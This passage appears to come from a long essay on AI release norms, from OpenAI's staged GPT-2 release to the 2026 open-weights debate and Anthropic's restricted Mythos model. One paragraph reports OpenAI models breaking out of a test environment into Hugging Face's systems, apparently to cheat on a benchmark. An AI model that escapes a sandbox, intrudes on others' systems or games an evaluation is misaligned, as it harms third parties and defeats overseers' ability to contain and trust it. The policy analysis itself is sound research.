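4. They should praise researchers who identify harmful consequences.
5. Conferences and journals should judge how well authors have discussed consequences.
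6. They should use a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

The requested computing figures serve a security purpose as well as an environmental one, because they indicate how much a malicious group would have to spend to build something similar. For research on manipulating video, the Partnership wanted authors to mention legitimate uses, such as film effects, and defences, such as detection software.

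The Partnership also suggested that authors focus on what their own paper adds, and write more if the contribution is larger. This advice is badly suited to the slow drip problem. The Partnership acknowledged in a footnote that a small improvement could push a harmful technology past a tipping point, but it left such cases to the separate review, where reviewers would first have to identify them.

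Two years after a laboratory started the debate by refusing to release a model, the main guidance for the field was mostly about disclosure. Five of the six recommendations ask researchers to say more about their work or think about it sooner. Only the last covers withholding material, by removing parts of a paper, releasing a model in stages or limiting access to code. The Partnership thought this should be rare, and that for most research the responsible choice was to publish as widely as possible.

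Synthetic media had also become less prominent. The Partnership discussed deepfakes briefly and listed research that lets machines impersonate people among the kinds that deserve extra scrutiny. But its longer examples of controversial research were about face recognition and software said to predict criminality from a photograph.

The Partnership had no means of enforcing the recommendations and said they did not represent the views of any particular member. The last two largely matched existing practice at NeurIPS, which already had rules on discussing social effects and ran a separate ethics review. Some companies reviewed research internally but rarely published the details, so it is hard to tell whether the recommendations changed anything there.

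The Partnership acknowledged that authors might hide serious risks to avoid rejection, or play down their contribution to have less to write. It also acknowledged that a published list of possible misuses could give criminals ideas. It described the limits of the US advisory board on biosecurity, a possible model for AI. That board once recommended removing details from a piece of research, then changed its mind after the authors revised the manuscript, so nobody found out whether they would have followed the recommendation.

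Much of this guidance came from a fairly small group of people. Ovadya was one of the main contributors to the Partnership's recommendations, and Brundage, Hecht and Prunkl gave feedback on them. Crootof thanked Brundage and Clark of OpenAI for conversations that informed her article, and the OpenAI team thanked Crootof and Varshney for comments on its report. Because of this overlap, the similar advice in these documents is not strong evidence of agreement across the field.

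The Partnership also noticed a gap in its own work. It had mostly dealt with publishing, but AI companies often have no clear line between publishing research and launching a product. It called for common rules on deployment, like the safety standards in aviation.

In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published joint principles for deploying them. The principles were that companies should ban harmful uses such as spam and fraud, enforce the ban, reduce unintended harms such as bias, and share what they learn about safety. A company that provides structured access can enforce such rules on its customers, which Salesforce could not do with CTRL. But the principles were voluntary, and the three companies did not create an outside body to enforce them on the companies themselves.

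## The case for open release

Many of OpenAI's critics in 2019 accepted that people might misuse machine-written text, but thought that withholding GPT-2 would do little to stop this and would leave everyone else less prepared. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) tried to supply the good-faith case for release that a former OpenAI employee had asked for on Twitter. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind such models and had already warned about their misuse. He ended the essay undecided between releasing the model, which would bring misuse sooner, and withholding it, which would mean "fewer defenses available and less real understanding".

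### Science that outsiders can check

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a "bullet-point list" of dangers but nothing like a rigorous risk assessment. Without the full model, independent researchers could not study those dangers or look for ways to reduce them. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the model before the announcement, which made excluding academics look worse. EFF contrasted this with Google, which had published its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier. Many other groups were already building on BERT.

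Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, was more worried about trust. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Zhang trusted OpenAI's results, but thought the company had earned that trust by publishing earlier work that others could check. Zhang warned that "even if you do not lie, others will", and that readers would have no way to catch them if respected laboratories stopped publishing work that could be checked.

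Zhang's essay shows how easily an outsider could misjudge GPT-2. It originally linked to the wrong page of samples. After a member of the GPT-2 team pointed this out, Zhang added a correction admitting that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones. Anyone with the full model could have checked this by generating some text.

Later research supports the scientific argument. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists studies that depended on having a model's weights. In one, researchers traced which parts of GPT-2 work out the name that should complete a sentence, which they could not have done through a service that returns only text. Companies also regularly retire their closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. But the GPT-2 study used the smallest version, which OpenAI released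 on the first day, so while it is good evidence for publishing weights, it is rather weak evidence against releasing them in stages.

Weights alone also don't show where a model's biases came from, or whether it had already seen the questions in a test. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the training data for that. Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, lacked details about OpenAI's data when they rebuilt GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues could not tell whether they had filtered their web pages as OpenAI had, and their attempts to get details from OpenAI failed.

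The best reply is that scientists can check a model without everybody having it. Eric Zelikman, answering Zhang in The Gradient, suggested giving GPT-2 to some non-profit institutions under contract, for specific research. EFF asked for at least academics to have full access. OpenAI's partnerships provided some of this access, but only to four organisations. If a model is shared more widely, somebody may leak the weights. In 2023, Meta restricted its LLaMA model to researchers who accepted a licence, and the weights were soon circulating freely.

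### Do defenders need the model?

Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were "the best currently available tools for identifying fake text" (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Gokaslan and Cohen gave this as a reason for publishing their copy of GPT-2.

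That belief was reasonable in August 2019, because Grover's developers had found that large text generators were good at detecting generated text. But OpenAI's best detector, released that November, used RoBERTa, which is not a text generator. Training it required a large amount of GPT-2 output, and other researchers could use the samples OpenAI had published in May.

Samples are still a poor substitute for the model, because a detector trained on text generated with one method of choosing words can fail on text generated with another. A researcher with the weights can generate text with any settings, or from a copy fine-tuned for propaganda, and train a detector on it. So Cohen was right that defenders would benefit from the full model, though they could do more without it than Cohen suggested.

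Security researchers have argued about this for much longer. Staff at the security company Endgame co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with people from OpenAI, and they also published tools that criminals could use. One tool learned by trial and error how to alter malicious software until a detector missed it. Another release, EMBER, included a working anti-malware model that an attacker could study for weaknesses. A week after the GPT-2 announcement, they explained their reasons in *Why we release our security research*, a post now on the website of Elastic, which Endgame later joined.

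They argued that criminals already had easier and cheaper ways to avoid detection, and that defenders could fix weaknesses once they knew about them. They published the best known defence alongside each attack. They also advised researchers to consult people with no stake in the release, warn those it would affect, and expect public criticism.

But Endgame's researchers did not call for the release of the full GPT-2. They wrote that fake text, images and audio attack human perception, which can't be patched like software, and that some people will always be "unpatched" because they are new to the internet. They acknowledged that governments could rebuild GPT-2 but doubted that "every script kiddie on the internet" should have it. (A script kiddie is an unskilled hacker who uses other people's tools.) They wanted an organization to review dangerous models and publish a report on each, with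 a plan for reducing the harm.

People who had strong reasons to favour release identified an important limit on the argument for it. Publishing an attack helps defenders who can act on it, as banks can with voice cloning, but a reader who learns about GPT-2 still has to decide which comments to believe.

### Secrecy and money

Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, raised the fairness objection with OpenAI's staff in a live discussion, recorded in TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). According to VentureBeat, Anandkumar argued that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources but did little to stop malicious groups from copying it. She said OpenAI's caution was "not going to help because there's already so much available in the open".

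Howard had estimated what a copy would cost. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, took eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for training) a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed that it would take ten times the work:

- Renting a server with eight GPUs cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month.
- Ten such servers for a month would cost about $53,000.
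- Mistakes and failed attempts might double that, to roughly $100,000.

Someone willing to take ten months could instead buy eight GPUs and a machine to put them in for about $20,000. The estimate was good, as Gokaslan and Cohen valued the computing for their version at about $50,000.

Howard thought the most dangerous user would be a foreign government trying to influence an election. Such a government could easily afford $100,000, but a small university or charity might not have the money. If governments like this are the main threat, withholding the weights hardly affects the people producing propaganda, but keeps the weights from people who would study or counter it.

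The argument is weaker for other threats. A petty fraudster or someone harassing a former partner does not have $50,000 for computing, and the Brown students succeeded only because Google donated the computing. Howard also saw a benefit in making everyone wait a couple of months. Security researchers condemn people who publish a software flaw with no warning, and Howard did not want to promote "a norm that zero-day threats are OK in AI".

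EFF feared that if OpenAI made it acceptable to withhold research, the whole field might become "an arms race between corporate giants". Only organisations with a lot of data and computing power could do much of the leading research, and companies already had commercial reasons to keep it private. The expectation that everyone would publish was one of the few pressures on them to share.

Publishing a model's weights spares others the cost of training it, which can be large. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million. Running a model can still be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own hardware takes at least eight GPUs at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of the servers. Smaller versions can run on a personal computer, and people can rent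 hardware by the hour. Open weights therefore spread control well beyond the developer, but for the biggest models, mostly to organisations that can afford to run them.

### Who should decide?

OpenAI built GPT-2, assessed its dangers and decided who could have it. EFF was "not convinced that a single research organization is capable" of judging the ethical effects of its own work objectively. EFF wanted independent researchers from companies and public institutions to agree on a process first.

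EFF also objected to OpenAI's use of the security term "responsible disclosure" for its decision, because OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model and nobody could fix this kind of flaw, a point the Partnership on AI also made. The staged release OpenAI adopted in May largely answered the complaint about dates, but the complaint about who decides still applied because OpenAI chose its own partners and made the final decision at every stage.

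But a laboratory that publishes a model, as Salesforce did with CTRL, also makes a decision on its own that affects everyone. As Crootof pointed out, a laboratory that waits can still publish later, but one that has published cannot reverse its decision. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing its weights but cannot revoke the copies people already have.

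The argument for waiting is the strongest reply to the case for openness. EFF answered that waiting also does harm, because other powerful institutions would rebuild the model in the meantime while the public remained ignorant of what it could do. A later release also can't give students back the months they spent without the model. These losses are real, but for a text generator in 2019 they were mostly delays. The argument for waiting is much stronger if the possible harm is permanent.

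### The Photoshop argument

Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive and deceptive ones. Destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, work in the physical world, so society has to restrict access to them. Deceptive technologies work on people's beliefs and lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let ordinary people alter them, and Zhang thought society had come through "relatively unscathed" because everyone had heard of it.

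Zhang argued that openly releasing GPT-2 would help protect people by making them aware of what it could do. Few people read OpenAI's blog, but many had seen a website, built from openly published work, that generated faces of people who did not exist. Zhang still accepted a short delay for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, provided the developer committed to a release date.

Zelikman replied that text is different because people mostly use pictures online to support something they have said in words. A reader who distrusts a photograph can fall back on the words, but a reader who distrusts all text has little else to rely on. Websites could verify every user, but that would threaten anonymity, and people could sell their verified accounts. Readers could listen only to people they already trusted, but then a public forum would hardly work.

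Zhang's argument also fails for the most common use of deepfakes, which is making sexual images of real women. Such an image can humiliate a woman even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so public awareness does little to protect her. Photoshop is a poor example of a harmless technology because people had used it to make such images for years.

### What does a release add?

The Photoshop comparison raises the sensible question of how much worse a new tool makes things, which Kapoor and colleagues turned into a test. Several of the 25 co-authors came from organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, so the group was not neutral, but its method is useful to either side.

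The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm from misuse with the release minus the expected harm without it. The baseline for this comparison could be a world with only web search and older software, or one in which the developer offers the same model through a controlled service.

The test has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues did not apply it to GPT-2, but the evidence from 2019 answers most of their questions.

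| Step | Question | Answer for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Hobbyists, spammers or governments, to write fake news, comments and phishing messages |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens already? | Paid writers and simple templates already produced fake comments and propaganda in bulk |
| Existing defences | What limits it now? | Spam filters, and moderators who look for suspicious accounts |
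| Marginal risk | What does the release add? | Cheaper and more varied text, with an unknown effect on real campaigns |
| New defences | How easily can people adapt? | Detectors can help an investigator but make too many mistakes to delete posts automatically |
| Uncertainty | What might the analysis have wrong? | OpenAI could not see what most well-funded groups were doing |

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, the 774-million-parameter version was already public, and readers had found the full model's stories only slightly more credible. The marginal risk looked low, which supports OpenAI's decision to release it. In February 2019 the public had no comparable model, and nobody had measured what one would add. The later test with readers therefore does not show that an immediate release would have been safe, though OpenAI's critics had no more evidence at the time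 than OpenAI did.

Kapoor and colleagues do offer one reason to expect a low figure. They think disinformation campaigns probably spend far more on distribution, such as maintaining fake accounts and avoiding moderators, than on writing. If a campaign spent $80 of every $100 on distribution and the rest on writing, and GPT-2 made the writing free, the same budget would pay for only a quarter more posts. This argument is weaker for the fake net neutrality comments that worried Zelikman, because distribution is almost free when a government website accepts comments from anyone. That campaign lacked varied wording, which GPT-2 could have supplied.

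Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their test and found six incomplete. One was Ovadya and Whittlestone's paper on synthetic media, which described the threat from voice cloning clearly but hardly compared it with what people could do using closed models or other technology. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger. The only complete study, on synthetic child sexual abuse material, found that open image models were making the problem worse.

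They then applied this test to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. For non-consensual intimate imagery, they judged it "considerable". People can fine-tune an open image model to produce sexual pictures of a particular person, remove its safeguards and run it on a laptop, while closed services can at least try to block such requests. Supporters of openness often favour the marginal risk test, but it counts against them most clearly on the kind of abuse that gave deepfakes their name.

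### The trouble with small steps

Kapoor and colleagues say their test is not enough by itself to decide whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits and covers only known dangers.

Others object to how developers choose the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" version of the slow drip problem, in which the baseline keeps moving and nobody notices the total risk rising. The arithmetic is simple. If R0 is the risk before any release and Rn the risk after the nth, then

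(R1 − R0) + (R2 − R1) + ... + (Rn − Rn−1) = Rn − R0.

Small increases in risk from each release can add up to a large total increase. If every release adds 10 percent to the existing risk, eight releases more than double it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight models only against earlier ones a "slippery slope."

A developer deciding on a single release can fairly include earlier models in the baseline, because their weights are already public and nobody can withdraw them. This is a bad permanent policy, however, since every release then helps to justify the next. A biology test shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), an open-weight model that OpenAI assessed before release in 2025 scored about the same as other open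 models on practical laboratory questions. The best models were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The model therefore added little to what its rivals already offered, though it would have added a lot if none of them had existed.

### The same argument in 2026

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces a new dispute to the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, which came close to the best American systems in July 2026. While US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models, technology companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter supporting open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. They included OpenAI, which had started the 2019 argument by withholding GPT-2.

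The companies repeated much of the 2019 case. Defenders need models as capable as the attackers', they wrote, and relying on a few closed systems creates "single points of failure". They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. They also had commercial reasons to sign. As Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains, a chipmaker such as Nvidia gains from every additional model people run, while Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed ones.

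An incident that month supported the defenders' argument. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, closed commercial models refused to help on security grounds, so it ran open models on its own computers. Closed providers could fix this by approving trusted defenders in advance, but a victim without approval may not have time to apply during an attack.

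Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of both the GPT-2 paper and the 2018 report on malicious uses, replied for the company three days after the letter. He opposed a ban, called open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good", and agreed that they help competition. He disagreed with the letter about whether wide access favours defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well.

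Zhang's distinction between deceptive and destructive technologies applies here too, but a single model can now be both. Zhang wanted strict controls on destructive technologies, so the 2019 essay gives little support for releasing a model with dangerous biological capabilities.

Developers can make open models safer before they release them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers removing harmful material from the training data promising, because it leaves less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover. It also warns that safeguards for open models have fundamental limits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would allow full release only if the risk stayed broadly acceptable even after someone removed the safeguards or maliciously fine-tuned the model.

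Closed development has a political drawback that such tests do not measure. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but objects to a world where "a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier". Konwinski proposes a well-funded research commons, but "not openness at all costs". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on how safe a model has proved to be.

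Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. That would give developers less control over whether to release a model, as EFF wanted in 2019. But EFF thought laboratories should publish by default until researchers agreed on a process, whereas Amodei wants models tested before release.

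## The case that the warnings were misjudged and cost trust

Some critics accepted that laboratories might one day have to withhold a model, but thought OpenAI had picked the wrong one. They thought it had oversold GPT-2, and that the wider alarm about fake media focused on imagined political videos while people were already using deepfakes to abuse real women. The most serious criticism is that the public stopped believing later warnings as a result. There is good evidence that OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but much less that this reduced public trust.

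### Was it a publicity stunt?

Before the announcement, OpenAI emailed information about GPT-2 to selected journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until a set time. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* considered this ordinary practice, but objected that half the email was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing models in general, which led reporters to conflate the two. It concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not".

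The language researcher Matt Gardner wrote that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". Gardner knew of no researchers who had seen the large model, though journalists had. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human might also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said in CNN's *This AI is so good at writing*, "I roll my eyes at that, frankly." Manning pointed out that similar models were already public and that paying people to write fake reviews was cheap.

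*OpenAI's GPT-2*, by Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University, gave the fullest account of the hype theory while arguing against it. On this theory, OpenAI knew that journalists like stories about dangerous AI, so it withheld the model to get more coverage, which would make OpenAI better known and its safety work look more valuable. Lowe granted that OpenAI had courted journalists and that a non-profit could expect publicity to bring in donations. He had been an intern there in 2017 and believed the staff were sincere, but admitted that outsiders had to take their word for it.

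Lowe mainly replied that misuse would deserve attention even if OpenAI were greedy. That is true, but a company can raise a real problem and still exaggerate its own example. Lowe also defended OpenAI's published evidence, which included hundreds of unselected samples and the number of attempts behind each hand-picked one. He wanted researchers to discuss release standards at a conference workshop and draw up a "safety checklist". NeurIPS held such a workshop in 2020 and adopted a checklist in 2021, though there is no evidence that it got the idea from Lowe.

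CNN also found a supporter in University of Washington professor Ryan Calo, who worried that people could combine machine-written text with generated faces to make believable fake users. But OpenAI thanks Calo in its announcement for comments on a draft, so this opinion was not entirely independent.

In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) calls one headline about GPT-2 "overwrought". But she began to understand why OpenAI had hesitated when she prompted the 774-million-parameter version with the false statement that vaccines cause autism. It produced a fluent passage in support, with links to two real scientific papers on unrelated subjects. However, she had needed several attempts to get a coherent passage, and even that one contradicted itself.

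### Jack Clark's second thoughts

The best evidence that OpenAI overstated the danger of GPT-2 comes from Jack Clark, who was its policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) reviewed the misuses listed in the original announcement. He found that all of them had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that the effects had so far been milder than he had expected. The most disruptive use, filling the web with low-grade text to make money, was not on OpenAI's list.

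Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2. Very few groups had OpenAI's skill and money. Misuse became common only when companies offered interfaces that anyone could use. He also regretted that OpenAI had not run an experiment for each misuse it listed. It had tested whether readers believed synthetic news, for example, but not whether the model could help someone impersonate another person online.

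Clark's account carries some weight because he was criticising a decision he had helped to make. But he was also using GPT-2 to argue against policies he disliked in 2024, such as requiring a licence to develop AI, and he relied on his impression of five years of misuse rather than measuring it.

### When nothing happens

A precaution can be sensible even if the harm never arrives. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 5 percent chance that releasing a model now will cause serious harm, and that a delay would prevent it. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay, the expected benefit of waiting is 0.05 × 100 = 5 times as large as the downside. But in 95 cases out of 100, the release would have done no serious harm, and the laboratory would look foolish for having waited.

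In 2025, OpenAI described its earlier caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, disagreed. Nolan quotes his objection to a rule under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". Brundage also said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* warned against concluding that OpenAI "looked silly" without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake.

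This defence is sound, but people could use it to excuse any warning. It is fairer to judge many warnings together. If a laboratory warns of 20 unrelated dangers and gives each a 5 percent chance, the chance that none happens is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so their absence would prove little. If it had given each a 50 percent chance, the chance that none happens would be about one in a million, and their absence would show that the laboratory had clearly been exaggerating. OpenAI did not attach probabilities to the misuses it listed in 2019, so nobody can score its warning this way.

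Clark's lesson from GPT-2 was that "strong claims demand strong evidence", which seems to contradict Brundage's view. The two are easier to reconcile if the evidence required depends on how burdensome an action is and how easily it can be reversed. Reasonable suspicion was enough to justify holding back a text generator for nine months, because the delay did little harm and was easy to reverse. A licensing law is more burdensome and hard to repeal, so it needs much stronger evidence.

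### How "too dangerous to release" got into the headlines

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and that it was not sure this was the right decision. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release".

The phrase "too dangerous to release" was in headlines by the next day. Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), published in The Independent on February 15, attributed the judgement to OpenAI itself. Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019), published the same day, was more careful and put the phrase in quotation marks, so it was probably repeating an earlier report. The Next Web recalls a wave of such stories on February 14, the day of the announcement, but it is unclear which journalist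 used the words first.

Other outlets used different wording. The headline of Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* says the company "claims" the generator is too dangerous. TechCrunch's headline of February 17, which the librarian Charles Bailey recorded on his website in *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good*, says the generator is "considered" too dangerous, without saying by whom. CNN accurately wrote that OpenAI would not release the system because it feared how people could misuse it.

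According to The Next Web, OpenAI said it had not meant journalists to think it knew this model was dangerous. It said it was only unsure whether the model was safe, and was more concerned about text generators in general.

The "too dangerous" headlines had some basis, since OpenAI withheld the model for fear of misuse and so had decided that releasing it was too risky at the time. But readers would naturally think OpenAI had tested the model and found it dangerous, when it only suspected this. OpenAI had stated its doubts plainly, though the headlines mostly left them out. OpenAI should have expected this, because it had briefed reporters in advance and shown them fake news about stolen nuclear material.

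Seven years later, writers were presenting "too dangerous to release" as OpenAI's own phrase. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* begins by saying that OpenAI "declared" GPT-2 too dangerous to release. The article responded to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a striking ability to find and exploit security flaws, which Anthropic restricted to about 50 organisations in April 2026.

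Journalists described Mythos in much the same words. Both Nature's *Too dangerous to release* and Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the public. The announcement, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes it, used plainer language, giving the model's much greater abilities as the reason for not offering it to everyone. But Anthropic also warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe, so this time the journalists' paraphrase was closer to the company's meaning.

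### Did the alarm make things worse?

The publicity may have attracted people interested in misusing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion of misuse on public forums to media attention, and that discussion had declined by mid-May.

This explanation is plausible, because the people in these discussions knew little about machine learning and had presumably heard of GPT-2 from the news. But OpenAI did not publish counts of the discussions or compare them with interest in other new AI tools. OpenAI also cannot show how much of the attention came from the warning, since an impressive text generator would have made some news without one. The damage seems to have been small, because OpenAI later checked and saw no sign that these people had the resources or ability to do what they were discussing.

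Clark suspects that the warning also backfired by encouraging researchers to build and release copies. He thinks fewer groups would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had just published it, because fewer would have wanted to "prove us wrong". He names three models as examples, but some fit his claim better than others. The Brown University students who built OpenGPT-2 did want to show that copying the model was feasible. Salesforce released CTRL because it believed in openness, and might have done so without the warning. Grover's developers held back their largest version at first, partly because OpenAI's argument had persuaded them.

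### Political fakes and real victims

In the first year of deepfakes, Motherboard's reporter complained that commentators treated them as a threat to truth and forgot the women in the videos. The argument is strongest as a point about limited attention. Lawmakers, laboratories and conference organisers who spend time on a hypothetical fake video of a president have less time to help existing victims.

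The precedents from 2019 give this complaint some support. OpenAI's four research partners studied disinformation, extremism, bias and detection, and none studied harassment. The NeurIPS checklist's example of a harmful application is still deepfakes used for disinformation.

GPT-2 could only write text, so OpenAI had a good reason not to discuss sexual images when releasing it. The complaint about that omission is fairer for general guidance on publishing research, which also covered image and video models. But nobody has measured whether concern about politics reduced the help available to abused women. It may have helped them, because alarm about elections put deepfakes on the agenda of lawmakers who might otherwise have ignored the problem.

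Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports a broader version of the argument, that AI companies use dramatic warnings to distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. The linguist Emily Bender called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

### The GPT-2 story returns

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on April 7, 2026 was the first big test of the claim that GPT-2 had damaged the credibility of later warnings. Within a day, programmers on the forum Hacker News were discussing a 2019 Slate article about GPT-2, which the user surprisetalk (2026) had posted. One wanted somebody to compile all of OpenAI's overblown moments, starting with GPT-2.

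Better-known critics soon joined in. On April 9, LeCun wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" in a post that NewsX's *Mythos drama* reproduces. According to TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, he was responding to the security company Aisle, which said smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) criticises how companies report alarming behaviour. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 included a frightening anecdote about the model but left out the prompts and help that people had given it. The article suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy".

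At the end of April the BBC published Thomas Germain's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. According to a summary by the Japanese site TechFeed, Germain used the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld over fears of misuse and then released within months. Germain remarked that McDonald's would never announce a burger so delicious that selling it would be unethical.

The story resurfaced in June, when AbuAssar (2026) posted a link on Hacker News under the title *GPT-2: Too Dangerous To Release*. Another user asked what a company could publish that people would take as a genuine warning and not a marketing gimmick. The reply began, "I'd say it's almost impossible".

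### Did 2019 cost later warnings their credibility?

These reactions show that people remembered GPT-2 and used it against Anthropic, but not that GPT-2 made anyone more sceptical. LeCun mocked OpenAI's warning in 2019 as well as Anthropic's in 2026, so he was sceptical from the start. The Hacker News commenter who mentioned GPT-2 also listed several other episodes, including OpenAI's caution over its image generator DALL-E, and any of them could have made the commenter sceptical. People who post about an announcement are also more likely than most to have strong opinions about it.

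Others who knew the history took the new warning seriously. The programmer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to "build buzz", but that he expected Anthropic's caution to be justified. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Nature that Mythos seemed to be a "big deal". NewsX reported that Anthropic's claims had prompted discussions among financial regulators. If GPT-2 had badly damaged trust in such warnings, disbelief among these people would have mattered most.

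Polls in the autumn of 2026 found wide public concern about AI, but they don't show that the warnings about GPT-2 left public trust intact. The polls measured concern, and somebody can worry about AI while distrusting everything AI companies say about it. Most respondents had probably never heard of GPT-2. They had also lived through almost four years of ChatGPT, along with news about jobs, cheating and security flaws, any of which could have raised their concern and hidden a loss of trust.

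To isolate the effect of the 2019 warning about GPT-2, researchers would need to compare similar people who differ only in what they know about it. They could tell a randomly chosen half of participants about that warning, show everyone the same new one, and ask how much they believe it. This would measure the effect of hearing the story today, which is most of what critics worry about. Without such an experiment, the claim that the 2019 warning reduced trust is reasonable but unproven.

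### GPT-2 and Mythos compared

The Decoder argues that the two cases differ because Anthropic had evidence. It had specific flaws in real software, while OpenAI had samples of fluent text and a list of possible misuses. One of the flaws was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any computer running the OpenBSD operating system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and an automated testing tool had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

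Mythos could also turn flaws into working attacks. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts.

Some of the evidence came from outside the company. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

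Critics replied that much of this was not new. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype*, cites tests from 2024 in which GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of the flaws it was given. Newport acknowledges that those flaws were already known, whereas Mythos can find its own, but says that earlier models could do that too. Manning similarly objected to the GPT-2 warning because comparable models were already available. Newport's objection to describing Mythos as a sudden break with the past is fair, but the jump from two working Firefox attacks to 181 is a much clearer increase in danger than anything OpenAI could show in February 2019.

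In the June Hacker News discussion, minimaxir drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison, arguing that caution was fair in 2019, when nobody knew what good text generators would do to society. By 2026, in minimaxir's view, people understood language models much better, and the warning about Mythos looked like marketing. The argument is sound for GPT-2, because ignorance is a reason to go slowly. It is weaker for Mythos, because years of experience with chatbots are little help in predicting what happens when anyone can produce working attacks on Firefox.

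Warnings about software flaws are also easier to check. A programmer who maintains OpenBSD can confirm that a bug is real and fix it, and Anthropic can then publish the details without helping attackers. OpenAI had no such direct way to prove that GPT-2 would mislead voters, and the first survey of whether readers believed GPT-2's articles came months after the warning. Still, Nature points out that researchers without access to Mythos cannot easily tell whether all of Anthropic's fears are justified.

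## Did the feared harms arrive?

By 2020, people had warned that synthetic media would mislead voters, help criminals steal money, put women into pornography without their consent and let guilty people dismiss genuine recordings. The sexual abuse was already happening, and it has since become much more common. Criminals have stolen large sums with fakes, though nobody has a reliable total. Political fakes are now common, but there is little evidence that they have changed an election. Doubt about real recordings is the hardest of the four to measure.

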